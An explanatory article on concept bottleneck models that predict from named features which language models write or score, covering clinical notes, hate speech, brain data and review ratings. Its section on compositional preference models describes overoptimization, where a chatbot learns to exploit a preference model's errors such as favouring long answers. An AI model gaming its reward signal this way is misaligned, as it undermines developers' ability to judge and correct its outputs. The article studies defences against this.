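# Concept bottlenecks and prompted features: predicting from named features that language models write or score

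## Predicting through named features

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two stages. It first scores the input on a list of named properties, called concepts, such as "has black wings" for a photograph of a bird or "presses for a quick reply" for an email. It then computes the prediction from these concept scores alone. The design is attractive because a person can check the scores, the weight given to each and their weighted sum. For years it also required a great deal of human labelling, and much recent work on it exists because language models can now write the list of concepts and supply the labels.

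### Why ordinary classifiers are hard to read

Most current classifiers of text and images start from an embedding, which OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* defines as a list of floating-point numbers. A large pretrained network, called the backbone, turns each input into its embedding. The distance between two embeddings measures how related two texts are. In a 2023 explainer for lay readers, the programmer Simon Willison used embeddings of 1,536 numbers to find related articles among the 472 on one website. This method doesn't require knowing what the individual numbers mean, and Willison wrote that nobody fully understands them.

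That gap matters once a classifier sits on top. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, a paper on predicting outcomes from hospital notes, write the standard recipe as

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · E(x))

where E(x) is the embedding of the text x, w is a list of learned weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With BERT, a widely used text encoder, E(x) has 768 entries. Anyone can print the 768 weights. But a large weight on entry 412 tells a doctor nothing, because entry 412 has no name, and so nobody can say which facts about the patient produced the prediction.

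An older method replaces the embedding with word counts. Each weight then belongs to a word, so a reader can see that "urgent" raises the estimated chance of phishing. McInerney and colleagues place such models halfway between opaque networks and small models built on high-level features, which seems right. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, more than anyone will read. The weight on "urgent" also depends on the weights on "immediately" and "today", and "attachment" counts the same in "open the attachment" as in "there is no attachment".

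### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard form. It revived an idea that other researchers had applied to faces and animals in 2009, before end-to-end neural networks became more accurate. A function g maps the input x to k concept scores, c = g(x). A second function f, the label predictor, maps the scores to the prediction, y = f(c). The label predictor is usually linear, so it multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Since f receives only c, the input can affect the prediction only through those k scores. To convert an existing network design, one resizes a layer to k units and adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept.

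Training needs examples that carry both a label and a human judgement on every concept. The concept loss measures how far the scores fall from the human judgements, and the label loss measures how far the prediction falls from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising them:

- Independent training fits f to the human concept labels and g to the inputs, then joins the two. In use, f receives estimates from g, although it learned from true values.
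- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to the mistakes g makes.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was grading knee arthritis from x-rays on a four-step scale, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. The other was telling 200 bird species apart, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

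| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the bird photos by two to seven percentage points. Joint training came closest to the standard network's accuracy on the birds, but it also lets the label loss change the concepts. This did not make the concept scores less accurate. They were wrong 3.1% of the time under joint training and 3.4% under the other two modes. Whether an accurate score can also carry information beyond its concept became one of the main disputes in the field.

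The bottleneck also lets a person intervene by changing a concept score by hand, after which the model recomputes its prediction. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur can set that score to zero and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model and does not show what causes what in the world. Swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it, so correcting its score can still improve the prediction.

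### A worked example

Consider a phishing classifier with three yes/no concepts: the email applies time pressure, it asks the reader to open an attachment, and it asks for a reply. All the numbers here are invented. The label predictor is a logistic model with an intercept of −2.0 and weights of 1.5 for time pressure, 2.0 for the attachment and 1.0 for the reply:

p(phishing) = σ(−2.0 + 1.5 × pressure + 2.0 × attachment + 1.0 × reply)

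An email with none of the three features gets σ(−2.0), or about 12%. Another email reads: "Your permit expires tonight. The attached notice is for your records and you need not open it." If the scorer returns yes for time pressure, yes for the attachment and no for the reply, the sum is −2.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 82%, so the filter blocks the message.

A person looking at the three scores can spot the error, because the email mentions an attachment without asking anyone to open it. Setting that score to 0 lowers the sum to −0.5 and the probability to about 38%, so a filter with a threshold of 50% lets the message through. The concept's weight of 2.0 multiplies the odds of phishing by e², about 7.4, and removing the concept divides them by the same factor. A person can't make a comparable correction to entry 412 of an embedding.

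### What the labels cost

To train the scorer in the usual way, someone would have to read every training email and answer all three questions. That is manageable for three questions, but the bird data set has 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes each, or about 3.7 million judgements. Each judgement came from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by taking a majority vote within each species, so every crow in the data is labelled as having black wings if most crows are. They then dropped the rare attributes, leaving 112.

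Labeling the knee data required radiologists, and the labels were still incomplete. The study that collected the x-rays had assessed most of the features only in participants who showed definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, and had to merge the two lowest grades because the concepts could no longer separate them. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes concept labels as subjective as well as costly, and the bird labels support that description.

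Labeling concepts by hand can help where experts agree on the concepts in advance and inspect every case anyway. On knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it, and a doctor who is already looking at an x-ray may not need long to add a few labels. Most tasks don't meet these conditions, and annotators have to go through the whole data set again for each new concept. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), the need for labels on every sample held back the early attribute-based methods, and models trained on paired images and text have since removed that need.

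### Two jobs for a language model

A language model can both name the concepts and score them. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps for images. If no list of concepts exists, the designer asks a model such as ChatGPT for understandable descriptions that help tell the classes apart. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, then judges each image against each description. For phishing, the designer might show a language model some labelled emails, ask what distinguishes the phishing emails, and get back "applies time pressure" among twenty other suggestions.

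The most direct way to score a concept is to ask the model a question about the input and record the answer, which is then called a prompted feature. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health", which becomes the list [1, 0, 1] under the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?". For images, many systems instead embed the picture and the name of the concept with CLIP, a model that places images and matching phrases close together, and use their similarity as the score. A designer can also use the large model's answers as surrogate labels, in place of human annotations, to train a smaller scorer, which avoids calling the large model for each new input.

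A language model can score features that it did not name. In the chest x-ray experiment of McInerney and colleagues, a radiologist wrote the questions and a language model only answered them, from the text of the reports. In other text bottlenecks, the model often names the concepts too, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. The model may answer a question badly in either case, but when it also writes the list of concepts, it may omit the one that matters.

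### Two kinds of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate explanations that convince people from explanations that reflect how the model reached its output, and call only the latter "faithful". They warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be tested, which applies directly to models that predict through named features. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since almost every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

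A concept bottleneck can be unfaithful when it scores concepts or when it predicts from those scores. Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a score tracks the concept it is named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful scorer as one that minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task's inputs, so accuracy on other images does not establish that a scorer is faithful. Prediction faithfulness is the degree to which the listed concepts and weights account for the prediction.

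In the phishing filter, suppose the score named "time pressure" actually responds to exclamation marks, which were common in the hurried emails of the training set. A holiday greeting with three exclamation marks gets a 1 on this score, which raises its predicted probability of being phishing from 12% to 38%. The displayed sum is the one the model computed, but one of its terms has the wrong name, so this is a failure of concept faithfulness.

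Now suppose all three scores are correct, but the designer has added a residual, an extra path from the embedding straight to the prediction, to gain accuracy. An email that applies no pressure and asks for nothing scores 0 on all three features. The residual responds to something in the phrasing and adds 3.0 to the sum, raising it to 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 73%. The system blocks the email and gives the user three correct scores that don't explain why. Comparing the scores with human labels would have exposed the problem with the exclamation marks, but it would not reveal the residual's effect.

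Prediction faithfulness can also fail without any extra path. If the scores are probabilities, a person reads both 0.93 and 0.99 as "yes", but the difference between them can carry information about, say, the sender. Information in a concept score is called leakage when it goes beyond the concept and helps to predict the label. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of leakage.

### Where researchers part

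Some researchers propose prompting a language model for the features. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024), each number in the embedding is a language model's answer to a yes/no question, and training consists of choosing the questions. Each feature is therefore defined in plain words. The weakness is that the list of questions can be very long. The earlier question-based system that Oda and colleagues used as their baseline had 16,419 questions, which creates the same problem as word counts. *AnyBottle* (2026) criticizes concept lists with thousands of candidates for the same reason.

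Other methods start from a trained network. A post-hoc concept bottleneck leaves that backbone unchanged and fits only a concept layer and a label predictor on top, which takes little compute. Koh and colleagues had reason to doubt that this would work well. When they used linear probes to predict bird concepts from a standard network, the error was 9.3%, compared with 3.4% for a sequential bottleneck. But their network was trained on images and class labels, whereas most conversions now start from CLIP, which was also trained on text.

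Some researchers are more sceptical and distrust any concept name that nobody has checked. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that using meaningless random directions in the embedding as "concepts" can give competitive accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the names are right. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that bottlenecks with machine-made labels often predict correctly from low-quality concepts. In their example, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male celebrities from female ones. As a remedy, Debole and colleagues (2026) added expert labels on as little as 1% of the data, which gave more accurate concepts than the vision-language model alone.

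The sharpest disagreement is over leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage undermines both interpreting a score and intervening on it, and proposes a training constraint to remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, meaning that they lack information needed to predict the label. For example, a list of animal traits without "scales" will do badly on reptiles, and the three phishing concepts omit the sender's address. A model restricted to an incomplete set loses accuracy, and its concepts still cannot fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga would therefore accept some leakage, provided training also rewards the model for predicting well when a person has set every concept by hand.

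## Asking a language model questions and predicting from the answers

The simplest way to build a concept bottleneck for text is to use prompted features with questions fixed in advance. A specialist can then choose questions whose answers anyone could check against the text. A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to fit a linear model with 14 questions, because it has only 14 weights to learn.

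When a linear model computes a prediction from a language model's answers, the calculation itself explains the prediction. Asking the language model directly for a label and an explanation ("Is this email phishing, and why?") is easier, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches how the model chose the label. The model may write that the email presses for a quick reply when the label actually depended on the sender's address. *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)* (Muric, Delay and Minton, 2024) cites earlier findings that such explanations may not reflect the model's prediction or the facts in the text.

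McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that the way the language model arrives at each answer stays hidden. But each hidden step is now small, and a person can check its answer. Anyone can see within seconds whether an email asks the reader to open an attachment, whereas deciding whether it is phishing may take an investigation.

### From a clinical note to a score

McInerney and colleagues applied this procedure to hospital records in a system called CHiLL. They used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that fits on one graphics card, because sending patient records to an outside company is a privacy problem. Each prompt contains a note from the records and one question about it. For chest x-ray reports, a radiologist wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" For predictions about hospital stays, the researchers asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes in the data.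 They also asked whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening.

Given the filled-in template, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The simplest feature is 1 if "yes" is the most probable word and 0 otherwise. This throws away how sure the model is, so McInerney and colleagues also used a continuous score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

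Dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" leaves out the probability the model gives to other words. If "yes" has probability 0.30, "no" has 0.10 and other openings such as "The" have the rest, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

Many notes are too long for one prompt. CHiLL splits them into at most four chunks of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), runs every question on every chunk, and keeps the highest score for each question. If one chunk mentions an enlarged heart and scores 0.92 while the others score about 0.05, the note gets 0.92. Taking the maximum suits a finding that needs only one mention. It works less well for "Does this patient have clear lungs?", because a high score from one reassuring passage can override a low score from a worrying one, and a longer note has more chances to produce a false yes.

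The final step is a logistic regression on these scores.

ICE-T, by Muric and colleagues, requires the language model to answer yes, no or unknown, and codes these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5. This needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any commercial model. But it treats anything the record doesn't mention as halfway between yes and no, which is often wrong. For example, a medical record that never mentions drug abuse probably belongs to a patient without that problem.

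Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, add up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes" without normalizing the sum, so their score also drops when the model is more likely to begin its reply with some other word. They use open Llama models because closed services typically don't provide the probabilities this method needs.

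### How much accuracy the small models lose

McInerney and colleagues tested four tasks: identifying a patient's conditions, predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of notes, and assigning 12 labels to chest x-ray reports. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

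| Input to the prediction | Conditions | Readmission | Death | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT, a neural network | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Weighted counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Weighted counts of 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Questions, yes/no answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Questions, continuous scores | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
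| Flan-T5 asked for the label itself | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

The question-based model scores about 0.06 to 0.11 lower than a model that uses 30,000 word counts. It scores slightly higher than a model that uses 100 word counts on all four tasks, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The x-ray comparison somewhat favours the word-count models, because a computer program produced the labels from the wording of the same reports.

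Part of the loss comes from missing questions. Accuracy fell steadily when the researchers deleted features at random from the x-ray model, which suggests that adding questions would have raised it. The radiologist, while labelling test reports, also noticed many useful features that the 105 questions did not cover.

The continuous scores did better than yes/no answers everywhere. The death task, where the researchers could compare the model's answers about the ten diagnoses with the codes the hospital had recorded, hints at why. Predicting from the recorded codes gave 0.697, from the model's yes/no answers 0.699, and from the continuous scores 0.752. The continuous scores evidently contained useful information beyond the diagnosis itself, perhaps how severe the illness sounded in the notes, which would be leakage.

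Results were similar for research abstracts. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024), Balek, Sýkora and colleagues chose seven criteria from their earlier work on research impact. Llama 2 rated each abstract's rigor, novelty and accessibility as low, medium or high, judged whether it contained grammar errors and whether it mentioned replicability, and assigned it to research types and disciplines. The researchers used the resulting 62 features to predict whether a paper on coronaviruses had an above-median citation rate, and which of five grades a Czech expert panel had given a paper.

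On citations, the 62 features were right 59.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for word counts, 62.5% for SciBERT (an embedding model trained on scientific text) and 50.2% for a naive baseline. On the five grades, the features were right 35.5% of the time, word counts 34.3%, SciBERT 40.8% and the baseline 18.0%. The features' lead over word counts on grades was about five papers in a test set of 400. Adding the features to the word counts raised accuracy to 65.3% on citations and 39.3% on grades, so the features held information that single words did not.

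The best result for a short list of questions comes from neuroscience, where Benara and colleagues predicted brain activity in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. They had GPT-4 write 674 yes/no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" For each word in a story, two small open models answered the questions about the ten words before it. From these answers, a linear model predicted the activity of about 100,000 small brain regions, and the researchers tested it on two new stories.

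The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.116 across people and regions. This is low in absolute terms, but it was 26% better than an established interpretable method with 985 features and 5% better than BERT. The best Llama embedding was ahead by 7%. In one participant, 29 of the questions were enough to beat the 985-feature method, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118.

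The list of 29 questions is short enough to read in full, and the weights were plausible. For example, the question of whether a sentence describes a physical setting had high weights in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to places. The questions made the predictions checkable, and the weights were themselves the result, because scientists wanted to know what each region responds to.

Questions work less well than keyword matching when the exact words matter. Benara and colleagues also used 2,000 questions to match search queries to documents. The questions scored 0.45 and BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.77, where 1 means that the right document always comes first. Using both scored 0.80.

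### Comparison with asking for the label

Muric and colleagues tested on 17 yes/no tasks whether asking a language model further questions helps when it can already answer the main one. Twelve tasks were eligibility criteria for clinical trials, applied to the records of 288 patients. The other five concerned tweets on Catalan independence, company reports on climate, health advice, human rights cases and unfair terms of service. For each task, they had GPT-4 write four questions related to the main one, then trained a classifier on all five answers. If the main question is whether a patient speaks English, a related one might be whether the record mentions an interpreter.

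The average score rose from 0.683 to 0.845 with GPT-3.5 answering, and from 0.700 to 0.892 with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 with five questions and a classifier matched or beat GPT-4 with one question on 14 of the 17 tasks.

A good part of these gains comes from training the classifier on labelled examples, which the single question did not use. In a follow-up with GPT-3.5, a classifier trained on just one randomly chosen question averaged 0.76. Adding three more questions raised the average to 0.80, and using all ten raised it to 0.82.

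On some criteria the classifier may have learned little beyond which answer is more common. For alcohol abuse, and for whether patients make their own medical decisions, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions both scored 0.965, or 83 of the 86 test patients, and they would also tie if both always gave the more common answer. The researchers tried seven types of classifier on each task and kept the one that did best on the test set, which biases the reported scores upward.

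The hate-speech study by Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because it includes opaque models trained on the same labels. Social scientists helped draw up a list of adjectives such as "insulting", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". The researchers asked Llama 3.1 whether each adjective described a text, and used the probability of "yes" as the concept score. They tested the method on five data sets of hate speech, trolling and counter speech (replies that push back against hate). They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

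| Method | Offensive posts (German) | Open or covert trolling | Hate, neutral or counter speech | Type of counter speech | Counter speech or not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 asked for the label | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.270 | 0.203 | 0.438 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o shown five labelled examples | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.390 | 0.763 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| Adjectives, logistic regression | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
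| Adjectives, small neural network | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, trained on the task | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |

Llama 3.1 does badly when asked for the label, but a classifier trained on its answers about adjectives does decently. This is probably because the class boundaries depend on the annotators' judgment. In the data set with hate, neutral and counter speech, even the "neutral" comments contain toxic language, and a model that has seen no examples can't determine how the annotators separated the classes. A predictor trained on the adjectives can learn this from the labels. It scores about three points lower on average than XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on the same labels, but slightly higher on two data sets.

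Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues prefer the small neural network to logistic regression, but this makes the predictions harder to interpret. The network first multiplies each adjective's score by a factor that depends on all the other scores, then passes the results through a hidden layer. No adjective has a fixed weight, so a reader can't work out by hand what would happen if "insulting" changed from 0.9 to 0.1. With logistic regression the reader could, and it scores only 1.5 points lower on average, so it seems the better choice if the aim is a prediction that people can check. The same criticism applies to Balek and colleagues, who fed their 62 features into hundreds of small decision trees and then needed a separate explanation tool, and to the versions of ICE-T that end in a random forest.

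All these experiments are dated, because the language models that answered the questions are from 2022 to 2024. Better models give better features. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 raised the average for logistic regression on adjectives from 0.558 to 0.670. But better models also improve at giving the label directly, as GPT-4o's results on two of the five data sets show. An advantage in accuracy may therefore not last, so the lasting reason to use questions is that people can check the prediction.

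### The cost of many questions

Each question normally takes one language model call per input. Balek and colleagues needed 310,000 prompts to score 5,000 abstracts on 62 features. At the 5.9 seconds per prompt they measured on a gaming graphics card, this would take about three weeks, although the electricity would cost only around 15 dollars. Hosted models have since made such scoring much easier. The same researchers paid 96 cents to have GPT-4o mini score about 3,000 abstracts on a different list of features.

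A language model can avoid some repeated work by storing its internal processing of the text and reusing it for each new question. It also needs to produce only one word per answer.

Benara and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller network, to imitate Llama 3. They used Llama 3's answers on 123,203 snippets as training labels, and RoBERTa learned to give all 674 answers in a single pass. It agreed with Llama 3 on 88.5% of answers. The average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when they used RoBERTa's probabilities.

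Wrong answers do less harm in the brain task, however, because each prediction combines many questions about many overlapping snippets, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If one answer in nine were wrong in a phishing filter with three questions, a single mistake could change the decision on an email.

### Wrong answers and changes of wording

Benara and colleagues tested how well language models answer yes/no questions on 54 data sets with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but little better than chance for one simple question, "Is the input about math research?" The models answered yes for most texts from chemistry and other quantitative fields. The person who wrote the question meant to exclude those texts, but the wording didn't make that clear.

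The radiologist labelled 50 of the x-ray reports by hand. The model's answers about these reports matched the labels much better than its answers about diagnoses matched hospital codes, which are unreliable. McInerney and colleagues still call the results far from perfect, and 50 reports were too few to test the rarer findings.

Balek and colleagues compared two of Llama 2's ratings with standard tools. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the output of an automatic grammar checker. Yet they predicted the expert panel's grades (a correlation of 0.22), while the checker's output did not (−0.004). Perhaps the checker misses the errors that matter to experts. Or Llama 2 may have marked down abstracts that seemed weak in general, in which case the feature is useful but "grammar" is the wrong name for it.

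This matters because Balek and colleagues turn the features into advice. One of their rules is that raising rigor from medium to high would move about 17% of all the papers from a bad grade to a good one. That figure holds only if rigor causes the grade and the rating measures rigor. Llama 2 was given only the abstract, so an author could follow the advice by rewriting the abstract without changing the research.

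Small changes to a prompt can also change the scores. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues told the model to answer as a linguist, a content moderator or one of several other experts, or gave it no role. This hardly changed the adjective scores, which had an average correlation of about 0.9 between versions. Adding a definition of each adjective changed the scores much more. Their correlation with the original scores was only 0.63 on the German posts and 0.59 on the YouTube comments in the last data set. Macro-F1 on the German posts still barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.778.

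So the scores can change a lot while the predictions stay about as accurate, because the second stage learns new weights for whatever the scores now measure.

Fifteen colleagues of the researchers each looked at eight predictions and rated the five adjectives that had counted most towards each one. They judged 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. The share judged relevant was highest for replies that cite facts (62%) and lowest for replies that ask a question (25%), where an adjective may be the wrong kind of concept. The model mistakenly called one comment "sexist" because of the earlier post that the comment was replying to.

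With readable weights, a person can at least find out where an error arose. For one x-ray report, CHiLL correctly answered that the patient had consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, but its linear model had learned a negative weight for that feature. For another, the system predicted fluid in the lungs, contradicting the official label. A radiologist went through the features, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong.

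The radiologist had marked in advance which questions should support each of the 12 labels, and overall the weights matched these expectations only loosely. For five labels, the question with the largest weight was one the radiologist had marked. For "lung opacity", ranking the questions by weight was worse than chance at picking out the marked ones.

### Rating a chatbot's answers on named qualities

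The same method can be used in AI alignment. Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly under a preference model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A standard preference model is a large network that outputs one number. The chatbot can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, a problem called overoptimization. For example, it may write long answers if the model scores them too highly.

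Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, replaced the single number with ratings on 13 named qualities, including factuality, readability, enough detail and bias. A language model rates each answer on each quality, and the researchers rescale the ratings so that each quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the answer's length added, there are 14 features. Logistic regression then works on the difference between the two answers:

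p(answer 1 preferred) = σ(λ · (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two lists of ratings and λ is the list of weights.

One example compares two replies to a question about the Mona Lisa, one that correctly attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci and one that names an invented painter. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the three largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. The correct reply scores 1.05 higher on helpfulness and 1.41 higher on factuality, and the two tie on detail. These three terms add up to 0.26 + 0 + 0.26 = 0.52, and σ(0.52) is about 63% in favour of the correct reply. An overseer can see that half of the 0.52 comes from factuality.

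Having so few weights also made the model more stable. Go and colleagues trained pairs of preference models on separate halves of the data, used one model in each pair to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and compared the two models' scores for that answer. The standard models' scores diverged as the number of answers grew, while the compositional models' scores stayed much closer, even with only about 500 training examples.

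To test overoptimization, they treated an existing preference model as the truth, trained new models on its judgements, and again picked the highest-scoring answers. The gap between the new model's score and the "true" score grew for every method, but it was smaller for the compositional models, so in this test they were harder to exploit but still exploitable. The test only selected among answers from a fixed model, which is milder than training a chatbot against the scores.

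Finally, they used each preference model to choose the best of 16 answers, and had Claude 2 compare the choice with a random answer from the same set.

| Preference model | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, StackExchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, rated by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, trained from Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

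The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same underlying model. The compositional version is clearly better on conversations, but the difference on StackExchange questions is within the margin of error. Go and colleagues list as a limitation that no people took part in this evaluation.

Feature names can be misleading. With Flan-T5 as the rater, the largest weight was +0.420 on "fails to consider context", which read literally means that people prefer answers with this fault. GPT-3.5's ratings have the same problem, since the correct reply about the Mona Lisa scored 2.59 on this feature and the wrong one scored −0.24. The rating scale probably runs in the opposite direction to the name. Whatever the cause, an overseer who relied on the names and weights would draw the wrong conclusion.

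"Helpfulness" largely restates what the model is supposed to explain, because both data sets record which answer people found more helpful. McInerney and colleagues warn against the same problem with the question "Is the patient at risk of death?", which would predict death well but give a doctor almost no information. ICE-T has this problem by design, because the main question is always one of its five features. A designer can measure how much a model depends on such a question by removing it and refitting the weights. If accuracy falls sharply, the language model was making the real decision in a single hidden step when it answered that question, and the other questions explained very little.

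## Letting the language model propose which features to use

Fixed questions work when someone already knows what to ask, but often nobody does. A team that wants to predict hospital readmission might ask whether the patient smokes. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* that even this question can be refined endlessly, for example by asking whether the patient has quit or also depends on other substances. The team can't practically score every version. In the x-ray study by McInerney and colleagues, a radiologist wrote 105 questions and still left out useful ones.

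A language model can write the whole list of features at once from a description of the task or, for images, from the names of the classes. Such a list contains only what the model already associates with the task. Several newer methods also use the data. The language model proposes a feature, a program checks whether it improves the predictions, and the result guides the next proposal.

### Learning from errors: Text Bottleneck Models

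Ludan, Lyu and colleagues built the Text Bottleneck Model on this idea (*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, 2023). Each concept has a name, a description, a question, the allowed answers, a guide for choosing between them and a number for each answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0.

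The search starts with no concepts and repeats five steps, shown here for restaurant reviews:

1. Find the errors. The program looks for reviews that have similar concept scores but that the current model predicts badly. Suppose the only concepts so far are "atmosphere" and "food quality". A five-star review that praises everything and a three-star review that complains about a short menu both score +1 and +1, so the model has to give them the same rating.
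2. Propose a concept. GPT-4 sees up to 20 of these reviews with their ratings, plus the existing concepts, and writes a new one, such as "menu variety". A second prompt repairs ambiguous wording.
3. Score it. GPT-4 quotes the relevant passages of each review and then answers the concept's question.
4. Refit the label predictor, a linear or logistic regression, with the new concept included.
5. Keep the concept only if it improves predictions on 100 random training examples by a set margin.

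After 30 rounds there are at most 30 concepts, few enough to read.

The numbers assigned to the answers can distort the result. One example in the prompt is a concept for scam emails, "extremely generous offer", which scores such an offer as 1, no offer as −1 and an ordinary offer as −2. Since the concept has only one weight, an ordinary offer always moves the prediction twice as far as no offer, regardless of the data.

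Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets, mostly with 250 examples for training and 250 for testing. Six concern sentiment. The model sorts film reviews, product reviews and lines of poetry into classes, and it predicts a number for two sets of restaurant reviews and one of hateful comments. The other six cover logical relations between sentences, news topics, patents, the purpose of citations, fake news and partisan news.

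| Method | Sentiment classes, accuracy | Sentiment ratings, mean squared error | Other tasks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.745 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.593 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4 shown up to 10 examples | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.718 |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 0.643 | 1.781 | 0.494 |

The bottleneck loses little accuracy on sentiment. It does much worse on patents (0.464 against 0.604 for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5) and fake news (0.755 against 0.950). Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits into parts that can be judged separately, whereas the truth of a news claim may depend on when it was made. The comparison somewhat favors the bottleneck, because GPT-4 scored its concepts and none of the competitors was a GPT-4 trained on the same 250 examples.

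Three of the researchers rated the concepts from six of the data sets. They judged 25% to be redundant, 15% to be restatements of the label, 9% to be harder to answer than the original task, 6% to be subjective and 1% to be irrelevant. To check GPT-4's scores, they had students answer the same concept questions. For the median concept, GPT-4 matched the students' answers 89% of the time on one set of restaurant reviews and 55% of the time on fake news. GPT-4 scored one of the fake-news concepts, "fact checking", without access to any outside source.

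The concepts that restate the label are a bigger problem than they seem from the 15% figure. In five repeated runs on the restaurant reviews, the mean squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two runs with the lowest errors both included concepts close to the star rating itself, such as "overall restaurant quality" or "dining experience". The loop tends to keep such concepts because it selects for accurate predictions, and few questions predict a rating better than asking for the rating. A designer who chooses the most accurate run may therefore get the least informative explanation.

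Readable names make some faults easy to spot. In the task on logical relations, the label should depend on how two sentences relate, but the search found the feature "hypothesis truthfulness", which concerns only one of them. Earlier researchers had needed separate studies to show that models can exploit this flaw in the data set by predicting the label from one sentence alone.

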